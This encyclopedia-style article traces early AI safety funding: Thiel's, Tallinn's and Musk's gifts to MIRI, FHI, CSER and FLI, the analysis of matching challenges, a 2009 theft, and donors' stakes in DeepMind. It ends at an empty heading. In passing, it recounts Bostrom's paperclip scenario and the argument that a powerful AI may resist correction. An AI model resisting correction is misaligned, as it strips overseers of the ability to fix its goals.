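# Early AI safety funding from Peter Thiel, Elon Musk and other technology donors

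## AI risk research and its donors before 2017

AI safety is work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Between 2000 and about 2017, only a few small organizations did this work, and they depended largely on donors who had made money in software and internet companies. The best known are Peter Thiel, a co-founder of the payments company PayPal, and Elon Musk, who leads the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX. Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build the internet calling service Skype, is less famous but gave to more of the organizations than either. The oldest organization, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, opened in 2000 and became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013.

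### The worry in the 2000s

No AI system of the 2000s could do much harm, so the case for concern was about machines that did not yet exist. It started from the British mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 argument that a machine better than people at designing machines could design an even better one, which could then do the same. If each round went faster than the last, machines might far surpass human abilities within a short time.

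Nothing in this process would give the machine human morals. It would keep pursuing whatever goal its builders had set, with growing power to do so. Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, illustrated the point with a machine whose task is to raise the output of a paperclip factory. As Ough (2025) retells it in *The Misfit Prodigy*, the machine improves itself to make more paperclips and eventually turns first the Earth and then parts of space into factories. It does this without malice, because its goal takes no account of people. Bostrom classed this as an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's future prospects.

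If the argument holds, builders have to give a machine the right goals before it becomes powerful, because it may resist correction afterward. That was the reason for starting research decades early. The economist Robin Hanson took the argument seriously but did not accept all of it. In late 2008 he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the Singularity Institute's main researcher, on whether one machine could pull ahead of the rest of the world so quickly, which Hanson thought unlikely.

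### Why the usual funders did not pay

Sandberg (2024) writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that academic funders look for prestige, a track record, a clear target and a discipline the work belongs to. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom founded at Oxford and where Sandberg worked, had none of these when it opened. Its staff took money for related subjects and did what they could of their intended work on the side. From 2006 to 2008, for example, the European Union paid for a project there on the ethics of human enhancement. One member later complained that seeking academic grants pushed the staff into less relevant work, which private donors might then hold against them.

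Public money was available, but for topics other than AI risk. The European Research Council awarded FHI researchers €2 million to study decisions under deep uncertainty, after Bostrom's bestselling book *Superintelligence* (2014) had made the institute well known.

Private foundations had trouble judging the work. When Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, assessed MIRI in 2016, its staff found few people with the right background to evaluate the research, which did not fit into an established field. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) had recorded that MIRI had four full-time employees on salaries of about $36,000 to $80,000. In May 2012, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending MIRI.

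The Singularity Institute's stated purpose probably made it harder to get money from foundations. On its tax returns up to 2006, the mission read "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This was a strange goal for a charity with almost no staff, and a cautious foundation had fair grounds to decline to fund it. A rich individual who found the argument convincing could donate without peer review or a committee's approval. People who had built software companies were more likely than most to have met the argument, because much of the early discussion took place on internet mailing lists and blogs.

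### Four organizations and their first donors

The Singularity Institute took its name from the Singularity, a predicted point at which machines smarter than people change the world faster than people can follow. Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, had called for an institution to bring that point about, and *The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) set out the steps. In July 2000 he founded the Institute in Atlanta with Sabine Atkins and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur he knew from a mailing list for futurists. The Atkinses provided its first funding.

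According to MIRI's current account of its history, its founders originally wanted to speed up progress towards AI smarter than people, so its first donors were not paying for safety. The same account says Yudkowsky came to see the danger between 2000 and 2003. The change must have begun early in that period. In April 2001 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, gained tax-exempt status, which let US donors deduct their gifts from taxable income. Yudkowsky's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* already listed "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals designed to make it benevolent, among the Institute's subjects.

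The early money paid for essays, technical plans, Yudkowsky's time and a programming language called Flare, which the Institute launched in 2001 and cancelled in 2003. *SIAI* (2011), a prospective donor's review of the tax returns, lists research grants to Yudkowsky in 2002, 2003 and 2004, with a note that no public funds had gone into them because he was also an officer. The founders' circle most likely paid for his work directly. The Institute ended 2004 with about $32,000. It moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005, and Thiel first supported it that December. Its finances stayed fragile for years. In 2009 it reported a theft of $118,803, more than Thiel had put up in the 2005 fundraiser.

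FHI started with more money, though not because of AI. James Martin, who made a fortune in information technology and then wrote about the future, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005. According to Ough, this was then the largest gift in the university's history, and the small part that reached Bostrom was enough to fund a few people for three years. With extensions, Martin's school at Oxford paid FHI £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012. Martin was interested in the full range of the century's threats and opportunities, and in its first years FHI worked mainly on human enhancement. It hired its first technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. By Sandberg's breakdown, 60 percent of FHI's funding up to 2016 came through the Martin school, 20 percent from the reinsurer Amlin for a study of risk models in insurance, and 20 percent from private donors.

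Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees. Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?* puts his initial outlay at close to $200,000. The founders announced the centre before it had premises or long-term funding, and part of Tallinn's money paid staff to write applications for public grants. This was a sensible use of the money because Cambridge could offer prestige and academic disciplines, which the Singularity Institute never could.

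Tallinn was also one of five founders of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), along with the physicist Max Tegmark of MIT. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) dates the launch to May 2014. In an early profile, *Future of Life Institute*, FLI described itself as run by volunteers and credited its seed funding to Tallinn and Matt Wage, a trader who gave away much of his pay. Within a year of its launch, FLI had $10 million from Musk.

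The four organizations had ties to one another. Tallinn came to the subject through Yudkowsky's blog posts. The Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that the Singularity Institute ran from 2006 to 2012, helped interest Tegmark in it, according to Timelines. If that is right, the Institute's early donors helped attract people who later founded better-connected organizations. Tallinn went on to support organizations across the field. Fortune (2020) names him as a donor to FHI and MIRI and an early backer of the AI laboratory OpenAI, in addition to the two institutes he co-founded.

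### The main early gifts

Many of the early gifts to the Singularity Institute were matching gifts, in which a donor promises to add a set sum for each dollar that others give, up to a limit. Several of the same people also bought equity stakes in AI companies, which are shares of ownership that may or may not bring a say in how the company is run. These stakes do not count as gifts below because the buyer hopes to profit from them.

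The dates and sums for gifts to the Institute and MIRI come from Timelines. Those for gifts from Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, come from The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Donors Pour $583 Million Into Artificial-Intelligence Programs and Research* (2018).

| Date | Donor | Recipient | Sum | Form of gift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2000 | Brian and Sabine Atkins | Singularity Institute | Unknown | Founders' gifts |
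| 2005–2006 | Peter Thiel | Singularity Institute | $100,000 | Matching gift |
| 2006–2012 | James Martin | FHI | £1.3 million | Multi-year grant through his Oxford school |
| 2010–2011 | Jaan Tallinn and Edwin Evans | Singularity Institute | Up to $125,000 | Matching gift |
| 2012 | Jaan Tallinn | CSER | Close to $200,000 | Seed gift |
| 2014 | Jed McCaleb | MIRI | About $500,000 | Cryptocurrency (XRP) |
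| 2015 | Elon Musk | FLI | $10 million | Money for a grant program |
| 2017 | Reid Hoffman | Ethics and Governance of AI Fund | $10 million | Contribution to a pooled fund |
| 2017 | Vitalik Buterin | MIRI | $763,970 | Cryptocurrency (Ethereum) |

Musk's $10 million gift was fifty times the size of Tallinn's gift to CSER less than three years earlier, but it was a small part of overall giving to AI. The Chronicle of Philanthropy counted about $583.5 million in publicly announced gifts from nine wealthy donors between 2015 and October 2018, most of it for developing AI or training people to develop it. Musk's gift made up less than 2 percent of that total and was the only one on the list that went to an organization founded to reduce existential risk.

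### The change of scale

MIRI keeps a running list of everyone who has given it $5,000 or more and agrees to be named. As of April 30, 2026, MIRI's *Top Contributors* shows these lifetime totals for the Thiel Foundation, through which Thiel gave, and for three other large donors:

| Donor | Lifetime total to MIRI |
|---|---|
| Thiel Foundation | $1,627,000 |
| Jaan Tallinn | $1,631,447 |
| Jed McCaleb | $773,137 |
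| Open Philanthropy | $15,925,143 |

Open Philanthropy's total is nearly four times the other three combined. The figures are not fully comparable, because MIRI includes the matching funds that gifts brought in for donors active in the past five years, which covers everyone in the table except the Thiel Foundation. Tallinn's total may also overstate his early giving. Timelines records $823,000 in grants from him to MIRI in 2020, arranged through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. If MIRI counts those grants under his name and not the fund's, about half of his total dates from after 2017.

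Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025, also got its money from technology. Its main funders are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing good that achieve the most per dollar. Unlike the earlier donors, it had paid staff choose its grants. Before deciding on a grant to MIRI, they sent recent MIRI papers to technical advisers and academics for review.

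Most reviewers in 2016 found MIRI's research competent but not striking. The advisers doubted that it would do much for safety, especially if powerful AI arrived soon and was built with deep learning, the method behind today's systems. Open Philanthropy considered giving $1.5 million a year but settled on a single grant of $500,000, which was still about a quarter of MIRI's annual spending at the time. One argument for giving anything was that the reviewers might have misjudged the research, and conventional funders were unlikely to support it in Open Philanthropy's place.

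The second grant came sooner than planned, after a well-regarded machine-learning researcher wrote a very favourable review of one MIRI result, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy committed $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget, although its advisers on balance remained sceptical (Open Philanthropy, *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, 2017). That grant exceeded the combined lifetime totals of Tallinn and the Thiel Foundation. The increase was even steeper at Oxford, where Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018, ten times what Martin's school had paid it between 2006 and 2012.

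Most of these figures come from donor lists and Form 990s, the annual public tax returns of US nonprofits. Together, these sources show an organization's income, spending and stated mission, and the names of donors who agreed to be listed. They seldom show what a donor wanted or what was said in private, and they cannot show what would have happened without a gift, which is the baseline for judging what the gift achieved.

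The lists can have large gaps. MIRI's list omits the Atkinses and Robert F. Zahra Jr., who according to *SIAI* gave about $123,000 in 2007, almost as much as Thiel gave that year. Open Philanthropy ranks first only among named donors. The first entry under the largest contributors in MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* is an anonymous investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum who gave in 2018 and 2021. An anonymous cryptocurrency gift in 2021, apparently from the same person, was worth $15.6 million.

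## Peter Thiel's gifts to the Singularity Institute, 2005 to 2015

Thiel seems to have been the first rich donor to the Singularity Institute from outside its founders' circle. He and his partners had sold PayPal to eBay in 2002, and he was running a hedge fund in San Francisco. In December 2005, after the Institute had moved to the Bay Area, he offered it $100,000. He kept giving, later through his foundation, until about 2015.

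Thiel and Yudkowsky probably met through a small group of people in the Bay Area who hoped for both longer lives and smarter machines. *A Little Friendly Cooperative Competition*, a 2007 post on the life-extension blog Fight Aging!, described the Institute and the Methuselah Foundation, which funds research on aging, as friendly competitors that shared major donors and volunteers. Thiel was one of those donors.

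### Thiel's reasons for giving

Thiel gave his fullest explanation in a September 2007 interview with the journalist Ronald Bailey, published in the libertarian magazine Reason as *'Technology Is at the Center'*. He said that, as a rule, he donates to worthwhile causes that no market will pay for. In his view, some work benefits everybody a little while the cost falls on a few, so nobody has a strong reason to buy it. The payoff may also be 20 to 40 years away, which is too long for a company to wait. Thiel thought governments and universities avoided work that was unconventional or suited no political agenda. He considered such work "systematically underfunded" and called the Institute "a great example".

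Economists make much the same argument for public funding of basic research, and it applies well to AI safety. But it only supports funding the field, and Thiel gave little reason for choosing this organization beyond calling its staff "really smart people working on an important problem". He also declined to put a probability on the Singularity. He said nobody could have put one on a communist revolution early in the twentieth century either, yet people would have been right to worry about it.

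Thiel wanted to "hit the accelerator really hard" rather than slow AI down. Bailey asked him about Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had argued that people should give up AI, biotechnology and nanotechnology as too dangerous. Thiel answered that if virtuous people stopped, evil people would carry on, and that only a totalitarian world state could enforce a ban. His view suited the Institute well enough in 2007, because it still planned to build a safe AI itself. Boing Boing's *Singularity Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) passed on the Institute's appeal that May for money to build one.

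Thiel thought research on extending life was underfunded for the same reasons. According to Reason, he pledged $3.5 million in 2006 to match gifts to the Methuselah Foundation. This was more than twice the $1,627,000 that MIRI lists in donations from him over ten years.

In December 2010, Thiel invited a couple of hundred wealthy people in San Francisco to hear short talks from eight organizations, including the Institute and a group that hoped to found self-governing cities at sea. Xconomy's *Peter Thiel Challenges Silicon Valley’s Wealthy to Back “Breakthrough” Philanthropic Causes* reports that he conceded all eight might sound "really weird and really strange" to lay people, but he thought anything done for the first time would. By the following summer, the Institute was using his name to raise money from others. Its appeal, *The $125,000 Summer Singularity Challenge*, quoted his interest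 in "substantive research" on making AI friendly to humans.

### The challenges of 2005 and 2007

The first challenge ran from December 20, 2005 to February 19, 2006. Thiel matched other gifts one for one, up to $100,000. Other donors gave the full $100,000, so the Institute took in $200,000, about six times what it had held at the end of 2004. Thiel joined its Board of Advisors on February 13, according to Timelines. The post was advisory and did not make him one of the Institute's governing directors.

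The next challenge, in May 2007, had a limit of $400,000. Live Forever Club's *Thiel Foundation* puts Thiel's share at half. Fight Aging! quotes a letter, apparently from Thiel, that pledges $200,000, plus another $50,000 if other donors matched half of the challenge within 45 days.

A full $400,000 match would have brought in $800,000, counting both sides, but this almost certainly did not happen in 2007. The review of the Institute's tax returns in *SIAI* lists three large gifts for that year: $125,000 from Thiel, $75,000 from Brian Cartmell and about $123,000 from Zahra. These gifts total about $323,000 and made up most of the year's donations, so the Institute received less than $650,000 in donations that year. Thiel's gift was also $75,000 short of the pledge. He may have paid only as much as other donors matched, or paid the rest later.

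### How much a match adds

How much a one-to-one match adds depends on what everyone would have given without it, although charities usually tell donors that each dollar becomes two. The first challenge brought in $200,000, half of it from Thiel. If neither he nor the other donors would have given anything otherwise, the challenge added the full $200,000. If Thiel would have given his $100,000 anyway, and the others would have given half of theirs, it added only $50,000.

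A donor's dollar also adds less when the match is sure to fill, because another donor would soon have claimed the same matching funds. A late gift adds more if the drive is about to fall short. Khan (2010), in *Singularity Institute Research Challenge*, relayed such an appeal on the last day of a $100,000 drive, with $11,840 still to raise.

In *Good Ventures matching gift to GiveDirectly and grants to top charities*, a post about another funder's match in late 2013, GiveWell's staff wrote that most matching offers should not influence a fully rational donor. They made an exception for offers where the matching donor would really keep any unclaimed money and the limit was high enough that other donors might not reach it.

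Thiel's last well-documented match was in the winter of 2013. He offered one dollar for each dollar from ordinary donors and three for each dollar from "new large donors", people who had never given as much as $5,000 in total and now gave or pledged at least that much. He would pay at most $250,000, and MIRI warned supporters that it did not expect to reach that limit without heavy use of the three-to-one offer. MIRI's *Winter 2013 Fundraiser Completed!* (2013) announced that the drive had attracted ten new large donors and finished three weeks early.

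These terms allow a rough estimate of how much the drive raised. Thiel paid $250,000 in total, giving three dollars for each dollar from new large donors and one for each dollar from everyone else. Ten new large donors gave at least $5,000 each, which used at least $150,000 of the match and left at most $100,000 to match other gifts. If all the matched gifts had come from new large donors, about $83,000 would have used up the match. Donors other than Thiel therefore gave between $83,000 and $150,000, counting pledges and employers' contributions, and the whole drive raised between $333,000 and $400,000. A one-to-one match with the same limit would have raised $500,000 if it had filled.

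Thiel therefore paid more for each dollar raised, and in return MIRI gained ten donors who might give again. Carl Shulman, a researcher who had worked for the Institute, praised the design in a comment under GiveWell's post because it spent less of the match on people who would have donated anyway. He also cautioned that if donors came to expect such offers, some might hold back small gifts until they could make a large one.

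It is harder to tell whether Thiel would have kept the money if a drive had failed. The 45-day condition and the low payment in 2007 suggest that he meant the terms seriously, but his giving in 2010 suggests otherwise. In February 2011 the Institute's staff told GiveWell that $250,000 of the past year's income had come from him. His only known match in that period was at the December event, where he offered to match up to $1,000 per guest for each organization. Even if all of the roughly 200 guests had given the Institute $1,000, he would have owed it only $200,000, and almost certainly far fewer did. Most of the $250,000 was therefore probably not tied to a match. Thiel would probably have given the Institute about as much without any matches, and their main effect was probably on other donors.

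US tax law gave the Institute another reason to collect small gifts alongside Thiel's. To qualify as publicly supported, a charity normally must show that at least a third of its support over five years came from the public. Each private donor's gifts count towards that third only up to 2 percent of the charity's total support. Most of Thiel's money therefore did not count, while small donations counted in full.

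### Thiel's share of the Institute's income

Sources give both a date and an amount for only some of Thiel's gifts. The table compares these gifts with the Institute's revenue. Revenue figures from 2010 onward come from the Form 990 data in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, and the 2009 figure is the one the Institute gave GiveWell. Dashes mark gifts that MIRI includes in Thiel's lifetime total but does not date, and the shares that depend on those gifts.

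| Year | Thiel's gifts | Institute's revenue | Thiel's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2006 | $100,000 | — | — |
| 2007 | $125,000 | At least $323,000 | At most 39% |
| 2008 | — | — | — |
| 2009 | — | $631,794 | — |
| 2010 | About $250,000 | $914,898 | 27% |
| 2011 | — | $946,356 | — |
| 2012 | — | $1,633,946 | — |
| 2013 | $250,000 | $1,722,383 | 15% |
| 2014 | — | $1,127,845 | — |
| 2015 | — | $1,659,357 | — |

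Thiel's share of the Institute's income in 2010 was lower than its staff believed at the time. Speaking from memory, they told GiveWell that they had raised $500,000 to $700,000 in the past year, which would put his share at 36 to 50 percent, but the tax return shows a higher income. Counting only donations and not ticket sales, Thiel supplied a third of the total in 2010 and 19 percent in 2013.

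The dated gifts add up to $725,000, which leaves $902,000 of the $1,627,000 total undated. Thiel must have given most of this in 2008, 2009, 2011, 2012, 2014 and 2015, at an average of about $150,000 a year. The unpaid part of the 2007 pledge could account for $75,000 of the undated amount. MIRI credits the total to the Thiel Foundation. If the total excludes gifts that Thiel made in his own name in the early years, he gave more than $1,627,000.

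Thiel supplied at most 18 percent of the $8 million the Institute took in from 2010 to 2015. This limit holds despite the missing dates, because even if he gave nothing in 2008 and 2009, he can have given at most about $1.4 million in the following six years.

Thiel's money mattered most in the early years. *SIAI Fundraising*, an early draft of the 2011 review of the tax returns, concluded that the Institute could not have offered its services without his initial support. This seems right for 2006 and 2007. In 2010 the Institute took in $270,229 more than it spent, so it would have roughly broken even without Thiel's $250,000. In 2013 revenue exceeded spending by more than $1 million, and MIRI could have paid that year's bills without him.

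### Staff, California and the Singularity Summit

Thiel's gifts went into the Institute's general funds, so they can be matched only roughly to its spending. The Institute moved to California ten months before the first challenge, so the gifts did not pay for the move, but they did help pay for staying there. Salaries had to cover Bay Area rents, and the 2011 review in *SIAI* advised the Institute to consider moving somewhere cheaper. One reply to the draft objected that staff had to be near collaborators, donors and the press.

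The gifts most clearly affected pay. In 2006, when large donations began, the Institute replaced Yudkowsky's research grants with a regular salary, and its officers' total pay rose sharply. By early 2011 its four full-time employees together earned about $226,000, slightly less than Thiel had given in the past year. The Institute also spent about $15,000 a month on a program for visiting fellows, who received room and board and in some cases $1,500 a month. The staff told GiveWell that the fellows had almost paid for themselves through donations.

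The Singularity Summit was the Institute's most public activity. A biography quoted in Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* credits Thiel and Yudkowsky's Institute with creating it, together with Ray Kurzweil, an inventor whose bestseller *The Singularity Is Near* had popularized the idea of the singularity. The first Summit took place at Stanford University on May 13, 2006, when the Institute had only a handful of staff. The invitation, *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, lists Thiel and Yudkowsky as speakers alongside Bostrom, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter and Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory.

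The Summit later met in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. Thiel opened the 2007 meeting with a party for about 100 people at his house. At the 2010 meeting he met the founders of the AI company DeepMind, in which he later invested.

The 2007 Summit cost $101,577, about four fifths of Thiel's gift that year. Admission was free until 2008, when the Institute began to charge for registration and take sponsors. In 2010 the Summit made a small profit. The Institute's program income, nearly all from the Summit, was $158,891 that year, $282,134 in 2011 and $295,086 in 2012. Thiel's money probably supported the Summit for its first few years and then became available for other things. Some of the ticket income may have replaced donations, since MIRI's *2013 in Review* mentions supporters who bought tickets instead of donating.

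In December 2012 Singularity University, a Silicon Valley school that taught courses on emerging technology, bought the Summit. The Institute agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two organizations. The Institute's 2012 tax return shows $332,324 from sales of assets, probably mostly from the Summit. According to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), most of the proceeds went into a separate fund for a future research team rather than to daily operations.

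The sale and the departure of a program that taught rational thinking made the Institute much smaller. Its spending fell from $1.3 million in 2012 to $702,000 in 2013. The director, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters that the Institute had succeeded well enough in twelve years of building a movement to turn to research.

### The 2009 theft

In November 2009 an intern, Amy Willey Labenz, discovered that someone had been stealing from the Institute. The loss came to $118,803, nearly as much as Thiel had given in 2007 and 19 percent of the Institute's receipts for 2009. The Institute started 2010 with net assets of about $170,000, roughly two fifths less than the $289,000 or so it would have had without the theft.

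The Institute's tax return attributed the theft to a contractor, but Muehlhauser later wrote that two former employees had taken the money. Only one contractor had access to the accounts, according to a comment under *SIAI Fundraising*, and the controls on that access were too weak. The first police report listed a loss of $51,000, less than half the final figure, so the Institute was slow to learn how much had been taken. In a comment quoted by Timelines, Muehlhauser blamed "so little monitoring of funds".

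Other signs of loose bookkeeping predate the theft. The opening balance on the 2006 return was $70,179 lower than it should have been, apparently because the Institute had left some of its 2005 spending out of the accounts. Nothing suggests that anyone took this money, and later returns were consistent. But the Institute had recently grown from a few founders to a budget of several hundred thousand dollars, and it was not yet keeping proper track of its money. Thiel's gifts had helped it grow that fast, and the known terms of his challenges did not require it to hire a bookkeeper or submit to an audit.

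The Institute pressed criminal charges, partly to deter others. In December 2009 it hired Labenz as chief compliance officer, and she became chief operating officer the following April. Afterward, only she and the president had full access to the accounts. Board members could view transactions online and reviewed them monthly. By July 2012 the courts had ordered both former employees to repay everything, but the Institute had recovered only several thousand dollars.

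Labenz's promotion and the stricter board were both good outcomes. Most of the directors had left by the spring of 2011, and three of the five then serving were major recent donors. Thiel kept donating after the theft, giving about $250,000 in the following year.

### Other donors take over

In the next large match, from December 21, 2010 to January 20, 2011, Tallinn and the entrepreneur Edwin Evans matched gifts to the Institute up to $125,000, more than Thiel had offered in his first challenge. By 2014 Evans was chairman of MIRI's board, a formal role that Thiel never had, and he was still a director ten years later.

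Tallinn's support may have carried more weight with outsiders than Thiel's. When Karnofsky of GiveWell told the Institute in February 2011 that few impressive people endorsed its mission, the staff named these two donors. They added that Tallinn had spent several days looking around the Bay Area for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and had found none. Karnofsky already knew about Thiel and was unmoved, but he said a conversation with Tallinn might push him towards changing his mind. They corresponded that spring, but GiveWell still declined to recommend the Institute a year later.

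For the winter drive of 2012, eight donors offered to match up to $115,000 in gifts to the Institute. Thiel was not one of them. The eight included Evans, Zahra and Mihály Barasz, a Google employee who also did research with the Institute. The Institute first set the deadline at January 5, 2013, but MIRI's *2012 Winter Matching Challenge a Success!* (2013) gives the closing date as January 20. The extra two weeks suggest that donors were slow to claim the match, though they eventually did, and the drive raised $230,000. Thiel's three-to-one offer a year later had a limit more than twice as high and filled well before its deadline.

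By 2013 Thiel was no longer the largest donor. For that year, MIRI counted $525,000 in cryptocurrency from Jed McCaleb, $250,000 from Thiel and $100,000 from Tallinn. Other individuals and their employers gave $690,000, nearly three times as much as Thiel. *2015 MIRI Summer Fundraiser* (Soares, 2015) reports that 263 donors gave $631,957 that summer, in MIRI's biggest drive up to that time.

Thiel's support ended around this time, about ten years before he attacked Yudkowsky in a series of closed-door lectures. MIRI's revenue still rose, from $1.66 million in 2015 to $2.36 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's first grant to MIRI, of $500,000, was twice the most Thiel is known to have given in a single year.

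## Donors as investors in DeepMind and Vicarious

In December 2010, the month of Thiel's evening for unusual charities, his venture capital firm Founders Fund invested about $2.3 million in DeepMind. DeepMind was a new London company trying to build a machine as intelligent as a person. The investment was larger than the total of Thiel's gifts that MIRI lists over ten years. Musk and Tallinn later bought smaller stakes in DeepMind, and Musk also invested in Vicarious, a Californian company with a similar aim.

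One reason people who feared advanced AI invested in companies building it is that an owner can learn things an outsider cannot. Companies usually keep their shareholders informed, and a large shareholder may get a seat on the board, which decides who runs the company. A worried investor could hope for early warning of a dangerous system, and perhaps for a chance to persuade the founders to be more cautious.

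In a CNBC interview on June 17, 2014, Musk said he had not invested in DeepMind and Vicarious to make a return. "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on," he explained, as Weiss (2014) reported the next day in *Elon Musk*. He mentioned the *Terminator* films as an example of how AI might turn out badly. When the interviewers asked what anyone could do about such dangers, he said he did not know. He described investing as a way to watch AI companies and offered no plan for steering them. He could no longer watch DeepMind this way, because Google had bought the company five months earlier.

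Thiel probably had other reasons to invest. He had said in 2007 that he wanted to speed up AI, and he liked to back ideas that other investors dismissed. An AI company with no product fitted both preferences.

### The introduction at the 2010 Summit

DeepMind had three founders. Demis Hassabis was a neuroscientist who had earlier run a video game company. Shane Legg, an AI researcher, had helped popularize the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), meaning a machine that can do anything the human brain can do. Mustafa Suleyman was more interested in practical uses, such as better pagers for nurses.

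Legg already knew people in Yudkowsky's circle. According to *Book Review*, an August 2026 essay on the blog Millicosm, he took Hassabis to the Singularity Summit in San Francisco and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to Thiel. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times article based on interviews with more than 80 people, also credits Yudkowsky with the introduction to Thiel.

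Hassabis told the newspaper that he had prepared for the meeting for a year. He had once been the second-best chess player in the world in his age group, and he knew that Thiel loved chess. The journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who has written a history of DeepMind, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series* that Hassabis first talked about the balance between the bishop and the knight, without mentioning his company. In Mallaby's account, Thiel then invited him to his house the next day to hear the pitch. Metz and colleagues set the chess conversation at a party in Thiel's house, but they agree that Hassabis opened with chess.

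Thiel wanted DeepMind to move to Silicon Valley. Hassabis later said that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and needed some persuasion to let the company stay in London.

Blockworks' *Investor relations is shaping the future* takes its figure of $2.3 million for nearly half the company from Mallaby's book. Mallaby has rounded it to $2 million in talks, and the New York Times gives £1.4 million, or roughly $2.25 million. These figures probably all refer to the same payment, and they imply that the whole company was worth $4 million to $5 million.

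The price was low because the founders had hardly anyone else to ask, and Mallaby writes that "there was no plan B". David Gammon, one of the few other willing investors, would not commit until Hassabis and Suleyman had pitched the company to his wife and three sons at his home, after which the family voted to invest.

Yudkowsky's introduction therefore mattered, although Hassabis was determined enough to have reached Thiel another way. Thiel's donations had also helped pay for the early Summits, and the event later brought him a very profitable investment.

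### Thiel draws back, and Musk and Tallinn buy in

Founders Fund put one of its partners, Luke Nosek, on DeepMind's board. Nosek travelled to London for the meetings and came back enthusiastic. The other partners did not attend, and as DeepMind asked for larger sums, they wanted to know what it would sell. Mallaby told the podcaster Tim Ferriss in June 2026 that this question exasperated Hassabis, who thought AGI would change or replace every existing product.

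By late 2012 Thiel did not want to invest more. *Book review*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong about Mallaby's history, attributes this to the cost and to AI having become too mainstream. The reviewer finds the second reason bizarre for 2012, but it makes more sense given what happened that autumn. Geoffrey Hinton, a professor at the University of Toronto, and two students showed that a neural network could recognize objects in photographs far better than expected. They then auctioned their services to the big technology companies, and Google won with a bid of $44 million. DeepMind joined the bidding but soon dropped out. Thiel had bought half of DeepMind for $2.3 million when nobody else was interested, and he could not expect another bargain like that.

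DeepMind set out to raise $65 million in its third round, in 2013. By then, its researchers were training an AI system to play old Atari games such as Breakout, giving it only the pixels on the screen and the score. Many investors had grown up with these games, so the demonstration appealed to them. But Founders Fund backed out of a promise to invest $10 million when the round was almost complete, and DeepMind nearly missed its payroll before Hassabis found a replacement.

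Mallaby told Ferriss that Founders Fund declined to lead this round but put some money into it, so the firm still invested after Thiel's refusal. Nosek may have persuaded partners who no longer wanted to make a large investment to make a smaller one.

Musk met Hassabis through the same circle, in about 2012, at a conference run by Founders Fund, which had also invested in SpaceX. Hassabis then visited the rocket factory, and over lunch Musk described his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth. Hassabis replied that the refuge would work only if superintelligent machines did not follow people there. According to Metz and colleagues, Musk had not thought of this danger and was speechless. He invested soon afterward, despite his informal rule against investing in companies he did not run. He evidently remembered the argument, because he said in the 2014 interview that AI would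 chase people to Mars.

Tallinn's investment fund bought shares in DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 percent of the company. He did not take part in the first round. He also advised DeepMind.

### What the stakes were worth

Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders* lists DeepMind's main shareholders when Google bought it in January 2014, based on a return the company had filed with the UK company register. DeepMind had 16,406,358 shares. The values below assume the reported price of $600 million.

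| Shareholder | Shares | Part of the company | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% | $164 million |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% | $126 million |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% | $32 million |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% | $27 million |
| Elon Musk | 505,051 | 3.1% | $18 million |
| Jaan Tallinn's fund | — | About 1% | About $6 million |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% | $0.5 million |

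Founders Fund held more shares than any one founder but fewer than the three combined. Shareholders not listed in the table owned about 38 percent of the company.

The true price was probably somewhat higher than $600 million. Mallaby puts it at £400 million, or about $658 million, and Blockworks reports that Hassabis made $136 million. His shares would have been worth that much at a sale price of $650 million, which would make the Founders Fund stake worth about $178 million.

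Even the lower figure of $164 million is about a hundred times the Thiel Foundation's lifetime gifts to MIRI, but the money went to Founders Fund, not to Thiel alone. Venture capital firms commonly keep about a fifth of the profits and pass the rest to their investors. On those terms, the firm's partners would have shared at most about $32 million, plus the return on any money of their own in the fund. The $32 million is still about twenty times what Thiel gave to MIRI.

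The fund's proceeds were up to 71 times its first investment. Its multiple on all the money it invested must be lower, because it also bought shares in later rounds.

When Google bought DeepMind, Musk's shares were worth nearly twice the $10 million he gave to FLI a year later, and Tallinn's were worth more than three times his lifetime donations to MIRI. Both values are before subtracting what the two men paid for their shares. Thiel's known giving to MIRI stopped about a year after the sale, so MIRI, at least, received little of his firm's gain.

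### Vicarious

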